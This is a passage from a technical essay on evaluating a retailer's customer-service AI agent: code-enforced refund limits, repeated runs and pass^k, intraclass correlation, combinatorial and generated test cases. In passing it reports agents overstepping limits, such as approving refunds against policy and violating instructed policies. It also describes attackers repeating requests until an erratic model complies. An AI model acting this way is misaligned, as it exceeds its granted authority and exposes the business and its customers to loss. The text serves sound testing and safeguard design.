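The retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty with rules in ordinary code, such as the program that blocks refunds to the wrong card. If the payment system also rejects any refund above 100 dollars unless a person has approved it, a customer can't get a larger one just by persuading the AI. Even if unauthorised refunds were a hundred times as common as the retailer's limit allows, at 200 a month, they would cost at most 20,000 dollars a month.

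Telling the agent about the limit is a much weaker safeguard. IBM's Suja Viswesan, as reported by Digital Today, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, also find that putting a policy in an agent's instructions does not reliably prevent violations. They trained a separate model to check the agent's actions, which cut the success rate of attacks by 40 to 44 percent compared with instructions alone. The reduction is useful, but the retailer would also have to measure how often the second model fails.

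Code can enforce a rule only if the company's records contain the information it needs. In all the violations that Shang and colleagues collected, the agent used a tool it was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them. The code has to check the amount, the order and what has already happened. For instance, a cap of 100 dollars per refund would not stop ten refunds of 99 dollars on the same order.

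| Failure | Limit in code | What the retailer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a stranger's card | Pay only to the card used for the order | Customers whose card has expired |
| Refund that is too large | Reject totals above the order's price, and send anything over 100 dollars to a person | Whether the agent hands over properly |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Let the agent read only the signed-in customer's records | The sign-in itself |
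| Wrong statement of policy | None that covers every wording | The agent's answers |

*LEANGUARD* (2026) shows how much work such rules take. It turned only the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that govern tool use into 45 rules covering 43 tools. The rules take up 583 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An automatic drafting tool proposed them, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy they came from. A rule that is too strict can block a legitimate request, so the retailer also has to check that its own limits let such requests through.

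Checking each action adds little delay. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a similar system took less than a thousandth of a second to approve or reject a typical action, with 32 agents running at once. Blocking actions that broke the rules improved compliance without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. An engineer can also test a refund limit written in ordinary code in an afternoon, because the code, unlike the agent, treats the same request the same way every time.

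Limits on refunds and records would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from misstating the airline's policy. The retailer can test for ordinary policy errors like that one, because it can accept a much higher rate of them. The hardest failures to guard against are rare, serious and consist only of what the agent says, such as telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. Code can't reliably recognise every such sentence, but it can check whether the customer's order contains a recalled heater and, if so, pass the conversation to a person before the agent replies. A customer who asks about a heater bought elsewhere would still reach the agent.

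## Repetition: when to run the same conversation again

Suppose the retailer can afford 3,000 test conversations. It can write 3,000 scenarios and run each once, or write 300 and run each ten times. Some researchers urge testers to repeat every test, while others advise them to spend the money on new tests. The better choice depends on how much repeated runs of a scenario differ and on what the retailer wants to find out.

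### Why a second run can end differently

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a typical test conversation involves two models, the agent and a simulated customer. In the original τ-bench paper, every run of a task starts with the same instructions and database, and the models' random choices alone make the conversations differ. The simulated customer may mention the order number in the first message in one run and wait for the agent to ask in the next.

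Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not the rounding errors, which depend on the other requests in the server's batch. For example, in arithmetic with three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the rounded total to 1.01. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, doesn't help, because the seed controls only the draw. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that companies use to run models have begun to use arithmetic that removes the effect of the batch.

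How much replies vary between repeated runs depends on the model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent each of 876 harmful requests five times to small open models at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent.

For agents that take many steps, Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not make scores steadier. For one coding agent, the first differing token typically moved from the 5th position to the 56th, but the spread of its scores stayed the same and its success rate fell from 31 to 20 percent. When another agent tried to change the web framework Django, two of its runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put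 its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The retailer should therefore test at the temperature it will use in live service. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same messages, repeating a conversation would be pointless. The agent would not necessarily be more reliable, though, because a customer who worded the request slightly differently could still get a different answer.

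### Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time

Two measures summarize repeated runs of a scenario. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed, each averaged over the scenarios. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can try several solutions and keep one that passes its tests. The original τ-bench paper proposed pass^k for work that needs consistency, such as customer service.

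If a tester runs a scenario $R$ times and $s$ of those runs succeed, the estimates for that scenario are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{R-s}{k}}{\binom{R}{k}}\qquad\text{pass\^{}}k=\frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{R}{k}}$$

The tester then averages each estimate over all the scenarios. The second formula gives the fraction of groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

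These measures can distinguish agents with the same success rate. For example, an erratic agent might have an 80 percent chance of success in every scenario, while a predictable agent always succeeds in the same 80 percent of scenarios and always fails in the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in single runs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
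| Failures in 200,000 conversations | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Customers who write only once fare equally well with either agent. Those who can tell that something went wrong and try again do better with the erratic agent, which will have helped 96 percent of them by the second attempt, while the predictable agent will still have helped only 80 percent.

The predictable agent is more useful to the retailer, however, because once the retailer knows which requests fail, it can fix those failures or send the requests to human staff. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks for the same reason. They also describe an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly legal claims.

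An erratic agent is also easier to exploit. If it wrongly grants a refund one time in five, a customer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting the money. Larsen estimated this risk for harmful requests that a model had obeyed at least once in 20 runs. For half of them, an attacker could expect to succeed within about two tries.

The erratic agent is therefore better only when its failures are harmless and customers notice them. Jake Moffatt didn't notice that Air Canada's chatbot had given him a wrong answer, so he had no reason to ask again.

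### What a low pass^k means

Pass^k shows how failures are spread across tasks. A low pass^k does not mean that more customers will have a bad experience, because the share of failed conversations depends only on the success rate in single runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including retail orders and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single runs, and it succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5 percent of the tasks (its pass^20).

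Li and colleagues call this a steep drop in reliability, but it also shows considerable consistency. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be only 0.03 percent. Instead, it completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 runs and succeeded in about 36 percent of its attempts at the others. Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind in single runs, at 57.4 percent, but its pass^20 was 17.6 percent. Its failures were spread over many more tasks, so a company would find it harder to identify the tasks it can't complete reliably and send them to human staff.

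Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency directly, as the average of $(2\hat p_i-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs of task $i$ that succeeded. This average is 1 for the predictable agent and, with many runs, 0.36 for the erratic one. They used only five runs per task, and with so few the formula overestimates consistency. The erratic agent would score 0.49 on average.

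In tests of 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, even the newest models were only modestly consistent. The tests used temperature zero where the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

They also found that agents mostly chose the same kinds of action in different runs but often took them in a different order. The order would matter to the retailer if its agent sometimes paid a refund before checking the customer's identity, even if the final database was correct. The agents' use of computing resources also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, so a company can't budget from the cost of a single run.

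### How much a repetition is worth

Let $p_i$ be the agent's probability of success in scenario $i$. Over all the scenarios that customers might bring, these probabilities have an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$. If the retailer picks a scenario at random and runs it once, the result has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\sigma_b^2+\mu_w$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same scenario. The total variance is 0.16 for both of the 80 percent agents. The erratic agent's variance is all between runs of the same scenario, while the predictable agent's is all between scenarios.

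The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between scenarios:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}$$

It is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one. If the retailer runs $N$ scenarios $R$ times each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Repetition reduces only the second term. The same number of independent conversations, $NR$, would give a variance of $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/NR$. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the design effect:

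$$1+(R-1)\rho$$

With $\rho=0.7$ and ten runs of each scenario, the design effect is $1+9\times0.7=7.3$. The retailer's 3,000 runs of 300 scenarios are therefore worth 3,000/7.3, or about 411 independent conversations. The table shows how quickly the returns diminish for 300 scenarios:

| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Worth at ρ = 0.7 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
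| 2 | 600 | 353 | 462 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 395 | 682 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 411 | 811 |
| No limit | No limit | 429 | 1,000 |

The difference can determine whether the retailer releases the agent. Suppose 3.9 percent of the 3,000 runs contain an unhelpful answer. If the runs came from 3,000 different scenarios, the upper bound is about 4.5 percent, which is below the 5 percent limit, and the agent passes. If they came from 300 scenarios, they count as 411 conversations, the upper bound rises to about 5.9 percent, and the agent fails.

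The retailer can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures. If policy errors are equally likely in every scenario, 3,000 clean runs show that their rate is below 0.1 percent, however many scenarios the runs came from. But if the agent always makes the error in some scenarios and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information, and 300 clean scenarios show only that the rate is below 1 percent. Unless the retailer has other evidence about how the errors are spread across scenarios, it should count each scenario once, which means it still needs 598 clean scenarios to show that the rate is below its limit of 0.5 percent.

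### How strongly runs of a scenario agree

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation on recent programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 problems with two versions of the instructions and ran each combination five times, 15,840 runs in all. An automatic judge tested every program. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. With the more detailed instructions, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model.

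However many times the runs are repeated, the variance falls by a factor of at most $1+\mu_w/\sigma_b^2$, which equals $1/\rho$. In this experiment, repetition could have narrowed any model's confidence interval by at most 23 percent, and the median model's by at most 14 percent. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

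The 23 percent figure is not a general limit. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would probably make runs differ more. Most of their problems were either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. They tested single replies containing code, and say that conversations and tasks with tools need separate measurements.

Other evidence suggests that agents' results are less consistent when the same task is repeated. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, mostly ran each question 64 times and found correlations between runs of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.74 on questions that required combining several documents. For one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the success rate of 34.4 percent and the spread between runs imply a correlation of about 0.5. In the business tasks, the open model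 Qwen3.8-27B completed 11 percent of tasks in all 20 runs, failed 11 percent in all 20, and had mixed results on the other 78 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, unlimited repetition could narrow an interval by 45 percent.

Mustahsan and colleagues also advise companies to trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. This rule is too strict because the correlation, though useful for planning a test, is a poor way to grade an agent. Replacing the predictable 80 percent agent with one that succeeds 99 percent of the time in every scenario would leave customers much better off, yet it would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.

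Some of the variation between runs may come from the grader. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the grading model judged the replies inconsistently for 9 of those requests. Such errors make the agent look less consistent and lower the measured correlation.

The retailer can estimate its own correlation with a small pilot. Suppose it runs each of 200 scenarios twice, and 190 succeed both times, 6 fail both times and 4 succeed once and fail once. The failure rate is 16 in 400, or 4 percent, so the total variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Half the share of scenarios with split results, 0.01, estimates $\mu_w$. The correlation is then $1-0.01/0.0384$, or 0.74. This estimate is rough because only ten scenarios had a failure, but it is enough to choose between two runs and twenty.

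These calculations assume that one run doesn't affect the next. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, because otherwise the agent might find that an earlier run had already paid the refund. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) warns that runs can also be related because they share server conditions, which would make the results look more precise than they are. Spreading the runs over several days would reduce that risk.

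### The cheapest number of runs

For a fixed number of runs, running each scenario once gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate, unless $\rho$ is zero. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between scenarios is five times the variance between runs of the same scenario. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 scenarios 40 times each.

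Scenarios cost money too, however. Someone has to write the customer's situation, set up the records and work out the correct outcome. If each scenario costs $c_p$ and each run costs $c_g$, a budget $B$ pays for $N=B/(c_p+Rc_g)$ scenarios. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(c_p+Rc_g\right)\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

which is smallest when

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

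This is the formula that Zhou and colleagues use. If the retailer pays 5 dollars per scenario and 10 cents per run, and $\rho$ is 0.7, the best number is 4.6. With a budget of 3,000 dollars, its options are:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Worth in independent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 588 | 588 |
| 2 | 576 | 678 |
| 5 | 545 | 717 |
| 10 | 500 | 685 |
| 20 | 428 | 599 |

Anything from two to ten runs is nearly as good as five, so the retailer doesn't need to know its costs or its correlation precisely. At these prices, running 3,000 scenarios once would cost 15,300 dollars, 8.5 times as much as running 300 scenarios ten times, and would give 7.3 times as much information, so the smaller test gives slightly more information per dollar. But only the larger test can show a policy error rate below 0.5 percent without an assumption about how the errors are spread.

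If a language model can write and check a scenario for 10 cents, the formula gives 0.65, so the retailer should run each scenario once. It should also run each scenario once if a person has to read every transcript, because that raises the cost of each run. For their programming problems, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

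They conclude that the main reason to repeat their tests was to measure $\rho$, which is impossible with one run per problem. Two or three runs were enough for a useful estimate.

### When to repeat and when to add scenarios

Most of the disagreement about repetition disappears once the tester says what the result should describe. Suppose the agent gives unhelpful answers 3.9 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.7. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of two different measurements:

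| Failure rate to estimate | 300 scenarios, 1 run | 300 scenarios, 10 runs | 3,000 scenarios, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all live requests | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| On the test scenarios themselves | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Running each scenario ten times barely improves the estimate for live requests (first row), but it cuts the error for the test scenarios (second row) by two thirds. The first row matters for the release decision, while the second helps the retailer judge whether a difference in scores between two versions of the agent, tested on the same scenarios, is just luck.

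Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repetition for comparisons of this kind. Given the typical spread they measured on their 500 programming tasks, a tester needs to run the whole set about nine times per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of two percentage points. Detecting a one-point improvement with the same probability takes 36 runs per agent. Even then, the result shows only that the new version is better on those tasks. If it handles some kinds of request better and others worse, the retailer needs more scenarios to find out whether customers will benefit overall.

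Larsen recommends repetition for a different purpose, to classify individual requests correctly. Across 20 runs at four temperatures, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time. Using three runs drawn from all the temperatures raised the match rate to 95.1 percent, and using ten raised it to 97.8 percent. At temperature zero, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1.

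A test with one run per request still gets the overall failure rate right on average, because some requests that usually fail will happen to succeed and others will do the reverse. The 7.5 percentage points are therefore not an error in that rate. The majority verdict can hide a serious problem. If a model refuses a harmful request in 14 of 20 runs and obeys in the other six, the majority verdict is a refusal, but the request works 30 percent of the time.

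Broadwater argues that short tests understate risk, based on 90 safety and security prompts run at temperature zero. With three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect. With 100 runs per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5 and 7.8 percent, a difference the three-run test had hidden.

More runs alone can't explain that change, because repetition makes an average more precise without shifting it. Converted to the short test's scale, the long test's scores are about 0.88 and 0.92. The gaps are too large to be chance, so something else, such as the scoring, probably differed between the tests. The study is better evidence that repetition exposes prompts that fail only occasionally, since the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the long test for every model. Broadwater found that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20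 to 50 runs per prompt.

The retailer needs that kind of detail for a few scenarios, such as payment disputes in which a mistake would be expensive. It also needs to repeat conversations to check whether a fix worked. Suppose the agent fails in one scenario 20 percent of the time, and the engineers change its instructions. A single success afterwards is weak evidence that the change worked, because the old version would have succeeded 80 percent of the time. The new version must succeed in 14 runs in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 20 percent.

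If testers rerun only the failed conversations and count any that then succeed as passes, the erratic agent's score rises from 80 to 96 percent, but customers' first conversations still fail one time in five. The first result should therefore stay in the count. The rerun can only show whether the agent fails in that scenario every time or only sometimes.

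## Variety: how different the test inputs must be

A test can contain thousands of conversations and still have little variety, the spread of distinct inputs within its scope. Suppose the retailer writes 100 scenarios and has a language model phrase each customer's request in 50 ways, for 5,000 conversations in total. The 50 versions of a clearance return will mostly succeed or fail together. With an intraclass correlation of 0.7, the 5,000 conversations provide only as much information as about 142 independent ones. If all 5,000 succeed, counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate, whereas treating every conversation as independent would give 0.06 percent.

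In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured this kind of clustering in models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, so there were 400 combinations pairing a photograph alteration with a question alteration. Among the questions that the model Qwen2.5-VL still answered correctly when each alteration was applied alone, 28.7 percent failed under at least one combination and 21.9 percent under two or more. If the failures had been scattered at random, only 4.6 percent of the questions would have failed more than once.

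Variants are still worth running. Only about 0.5 percent of the combinations failed, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one combination that failed. A tester who tried one combination per question would have seen almost no failures.

### Changes with a known effect

A tester may not know the right answer to a new request but still know how it should relate to the answer to an old one. Metamorphic testing checks such relations, and Hyun, Babar and Ali (2025) use it to test the robustness of language models. CheckList, a testing method from 2020, distinguishes between changes to the input that should leave the answer the same and changes that should shift it in a known direction.

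For example, a customer wants to return a kettle 20 days after delivery, and the retailer allows 30 days. The agent should accept the return whether the customer writes "I'd like to send this kettle back" or "kettle no good, want money back". If the tester changes the delivery date to 40 days ago, the agent should refuse. Changing the date reveals more than rewording the request, because an agent that accepts every return would pass all the reworded tests.

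Rabanser and colleagues tried three kinds of change that should make no difference. They had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A program disrupted 20 percent of tool calls with faults such as timeouts. Another program changed data formats, for instance by renaming fields and writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The score for each kind of change was the success rate with the change divided by the rate without it, capped at 1.

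Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, but their scores for rewording varied much more. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy when the wording changed on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA's general-assistant tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a support agent has so few valid actions that a slight misreading often does no harm, whereas it can lead an agent searching the web to take completely different steps.

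The good scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30 percent chance of success on the first retry, 50 on the second and 70 on the third. Only about one fault in ten would then reach the agent, affecting 2 percent of all calls. A retailer whose payment service could go down for an hour needs a test in which more faults reach the agent.

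Dividing one average by another can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete, and complete ten it used to fail, its score is still 1. The retailer should therefore compare each scenario with its own rewordings.

Someone also has to check that the rewordings don't change a question's meaning or difficulty. One of GPT-4o's sample rewordings names Paris, which makes the task easier because the original question left the agent to work out the city. Wan and Wang had two people check 300 of their altered questions, and both judged that all 300 had kept their meaning.

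### Covering every pair of conditions

Some failures occur only when two conditions are combined. In one of Wan and Wang's examples, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question contained characters that a scanner might confuse. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five conditions with four values each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Combinatorial testing uses a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of values. For the retailer's agent, 16 tests are enough. In the table, rows show the order's status and columns show the payment method. Each cell is one test and lists the customer, the state of the order system and the style of the message.

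| | Card | Gift card | Instalments | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shipped | new, normal, clear | regular, slow, terse | guest, down, misspelt | business, outdated, angry |
| Part-shipped | regular, down, angry | new, outdated, misspelt | business, normal, terse | guest, slow, clear |
| Delivered | guest, outdated, terse | business, down, clear | new, slow, angry | regular, normal, misspelt |
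| Lost | business, slow, misspelt | guest, normal, angry | regular, outdated, clear | new, down, terse |

Any two values of different conditions appear together in exactly one test. For example, the only test with an angry guest involves a lost order paid for by gift card. No smaller set would cover every pair, because order status and payment method alone have 16 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. Covering every group of three values takes 64 tests, and covering every group of four takes 256.

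The evidence for this method comes from research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two conditions triggered most software failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and nearly all needed at most six. In a web server, about 40 percent of failures required only a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30 percent required a pair of values. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and says that covering combinations of four to six values can give very strong assurance.

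*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few conditions. That is plausible for ordinary code, because programmers seldom join more than a few conditions in one "if" statement. A language model has no such statements, and any word in the conversation can affect its answer, so a failure may require particular wording as well as a particular pair of conditions. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so a pair that causes a failure one time in five will usually pass if it is tested only once. NIST has a project with Virginia Tech on combinatorial testing for AI systems (NIST, 2024).

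The method can expose faults in language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. They used six of the 24 possible orders, chosen so that, across the six, any three options appeared in every possible order. For some questions, the model's answer changed in at least half of the reordered versions.

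Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations, so they knew which questions a model failed under at least one combination and could measure how many of those the method missed. For two Qwen models, sets of 25 combinations that covered every pair found 53 to 57 percent of those questions on average. Twenty-five random combinations would have found about 43 percent, and starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68 percent. Starting with the combinations that had made other models fail did best, at about 80 percent. These were small models answering questions about pictures, but the last result suggests that the retailer should record the combinations that make each version of its agent fail and try them first on the next version.

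The 16 tests in the table cover every pair of conditions, but they give little information about how often the agent fails. Even if they were a random sample of live requests, which they are not, 16 successes would give an upper bound of 17 percent on the failure rate.

### Requests of a kind not yet seen

A covering array contains only the conditions that someone thought of. A sample of real requests can show how much is missing from the list. Suppose the retailer takes 2,000 requests at random from its human agents' transcripts and sorts them into types, and 40 requests turn out to be the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future requests that will belong to unseen types is

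$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{2{,}000} = 2\text{ percent}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types that appeared once and $n$ the size of the sample. To see why, take one of the 2,000 requests away at random. The chance that its type is missing from the other 1,999 is 40 in 2,000, and the next customer's request is in almost the same position.

Two percent is too much for the retailer to ignore. If the agent failed on every unlisted request, those requests could make up only about 1.2 percent of the total without exceeding the 5 percent limit.

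The estimate has its own uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds however the types are distributed. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

For 2,000 requests, the margin is 11.4 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 13 percent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 requests. The usual error is much smaller, because a count of 40 rare events typically varies by about its square root, or six, which would shift the estimate by 0.3 points.

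Deciding what counts as a type is a bigger problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorted recordings from motion sensors by activity, which gave 14 types. Distinguishing the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement as well gave 78 types, and a larger share of the recordings belonged to types with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95 percent of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

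The retailer could get almost any answer this way, depending on how narrowly it defines a type. "Return" will have hundreds of examples, while "return of a gift bought in a clearance sale and delivered to a neighbour" may have only one. Types should be just narrow enough that the agent handles all requests of one type alike, because only then is a test of one request good evidence about the others. The retailer can check this by testing several requests of the same type, several times each. If some always succeed and others always fail, the type is too broad.

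The same counts can forecast how many new types a larger sample would contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, a 2026 paper on such estimates, uses the Good-Toulmin method for this. If the retailer adds a fraction $t$ to its sample, the expected number of new types is

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

where $f_2$ is the number of types that appeared twice, and so on. Suppose 40 types appeared once, 14 twice, 7 three times and 4 four times. Another 1,000 requests, for which $t$ is 0.5, should then contain about 17 new types. The forecast becomes unreliable when the addition is larger than the original sample, because $t$ is then above 1 and the later terms can grow very large.

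### When a test stops finding new failures

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the number of test conversations. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. Many kinds may still be undiscovered at that point, so flattening alone is not a good reason to stop testing.

Suppose the retailer's agent has 20 kinds of failure that each occur in 1 conversation in 1,000, and 50 kinds that each occur in 1 in 100,000. A kind with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ conversations with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Adding these probabilities for all 70 kinds gives the expected curve:

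| Test conversations | Kinds of failure found | New kinds in the last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 2,000 | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| 3,000 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| 4,000 | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 22.3 | 0.7 |

By the end, the test is finding less than one new kind per 1,000 conversations, but it has found only 22 of the 70. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says of such curves that "slowing does not mean exhaustion". Customers would meet about 43 of the 50 rare kinds in the first month.

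Even when the curve is flat, the Good-Turing method can estimate the share of conversations that will contain a kind of failure the test never found. In this example, about three kinds of failure will have appeared exactly once in the 5,000 test conversations, so the estimate is three in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. At that rate, about 120 of the month's 200,000 conversations should contain a new kind of failure. That would hardly matter if all 120 were unhelpful answers, but if one in 50 is an unauthorised refund, the agent will exceed its limit of two a month.

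In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned the cases in existing safety benchmarks into short rules and added the rules to an agent's instructions. They then had a language model write new cases and measured the share in which the agent still acted unsafely. As they increased the number of cases from 10 to 100, the share rose and then levelled off.

The curve shows a percentage, not a count of distinct kinds of failure, so its levelling off is not evidence that the new cases had stopped revealing new kinds. Any percentage settles down as a sample grows, even if every further case reveals something new. Chen and colleagues say that complete coverage is unattainable because the number of possible unsafe interactions has no limit.

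Even a true discovery curve describes only the source of the tests. If one language model writes them all, the curve may flatten because its output has become repetitive. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limitation, because an estimate based on generated requests predicts what else that model would write, which may differ from what customers write.

### Tests written by a language model

Chen and colleagues argue that a language model asked directly for test cases tends to produce obvious ones. To get more variety, they first had the model list sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and consider where each could go wrong. For example, an agent might find two matching records and pick one, act on an outdated figure, or fail to check that an action worked. The model then wrote 20 cases for each of 25 such patterns, varying the user and the urgency.

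They compared these 500 cases with 500 from a direct request, on three agents in 12 simulated settings. In all 36 comparisons, the agent acted unsafely more often with the structured cases. In a health setting with GPT-4o mini as the agent, for example, the rate was 69.6 percent with the structured cases and 20.2 percent with the directly requested ones. A simpler method, which asked for cases in each of eight risk categories, led to unsafe behavior more often than the structured method in five of the 36 comparisons, so much of the benefit may come from having any list.

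The percentages are only indirect evidence about variety, since 500 copies of one difficult case would also score highly. In a more direct comparison, another model labelled each remaining unsafe case by how the agent failed, at what step and in what scenario. The structured method found more cases that were new to the benchmarks. In one, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

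The retailer could build its scenarios the same way, starting with the agent's tools. A refund involves finding the order, checking the policy, calculating the amount and paying it. The agent can go wrong at each step. For instance, it might pick the wrong order when a customer has two for the same lamp. Asking a model for "50 difficult refund requests" could easily produce requests from 50 angry customers who each have only one order, which wouldn't test for that mistake.

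Different wording is a poor sign that test inputs will find different problems. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. From SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they chose 100 whose texts differed as much as possible. For the median agent, these tasks exposed an average of 22.7 failures, compared with 27.4 for 100 tasks chosen at random.

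### Choosing hard tests

The most successful way to find failures was to have a language model rate each task's difficulty beforehand. For programming tasks, the model rated five aspects, such as how hard the fault would be to locate. The 100 tasks with the highest combined ratings exposed 53.0 failures, nearly twice as many as a random selection.

The same selection was useless for estimating the success rate. Its estimates were off by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. An agent that fails 27 percent of all tasks would appear to fail 53 percent. If the retailer treated that result as a forecast, it would reject a good agent.

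Hard tasks also cost more to run. The 100 hardest cost $80 and produced 0.66 failures per dollar, while the random 100 cost $45 and produced 0.61. Choosing hard tasks therefore saves little money, but it saves time for whoever reads the results, because a larger share of them are failures.

Asgari and colleagues estimated the success rate most accurately on five of the ten benchmarks by sorting tasks into categories and taking one from each in turn. Compared with random selection, this reduced the error from 3.3 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but raised it from 4.2 to 13.8 points on a set of programming-contest problems. The method at first gives a small category as many tests as a large one, so the estimate can be badly off when failure rates differ between categories. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where a fifth of the tasks is only ten, the error was 10.8 points with random selection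 and 13.0 with categories.

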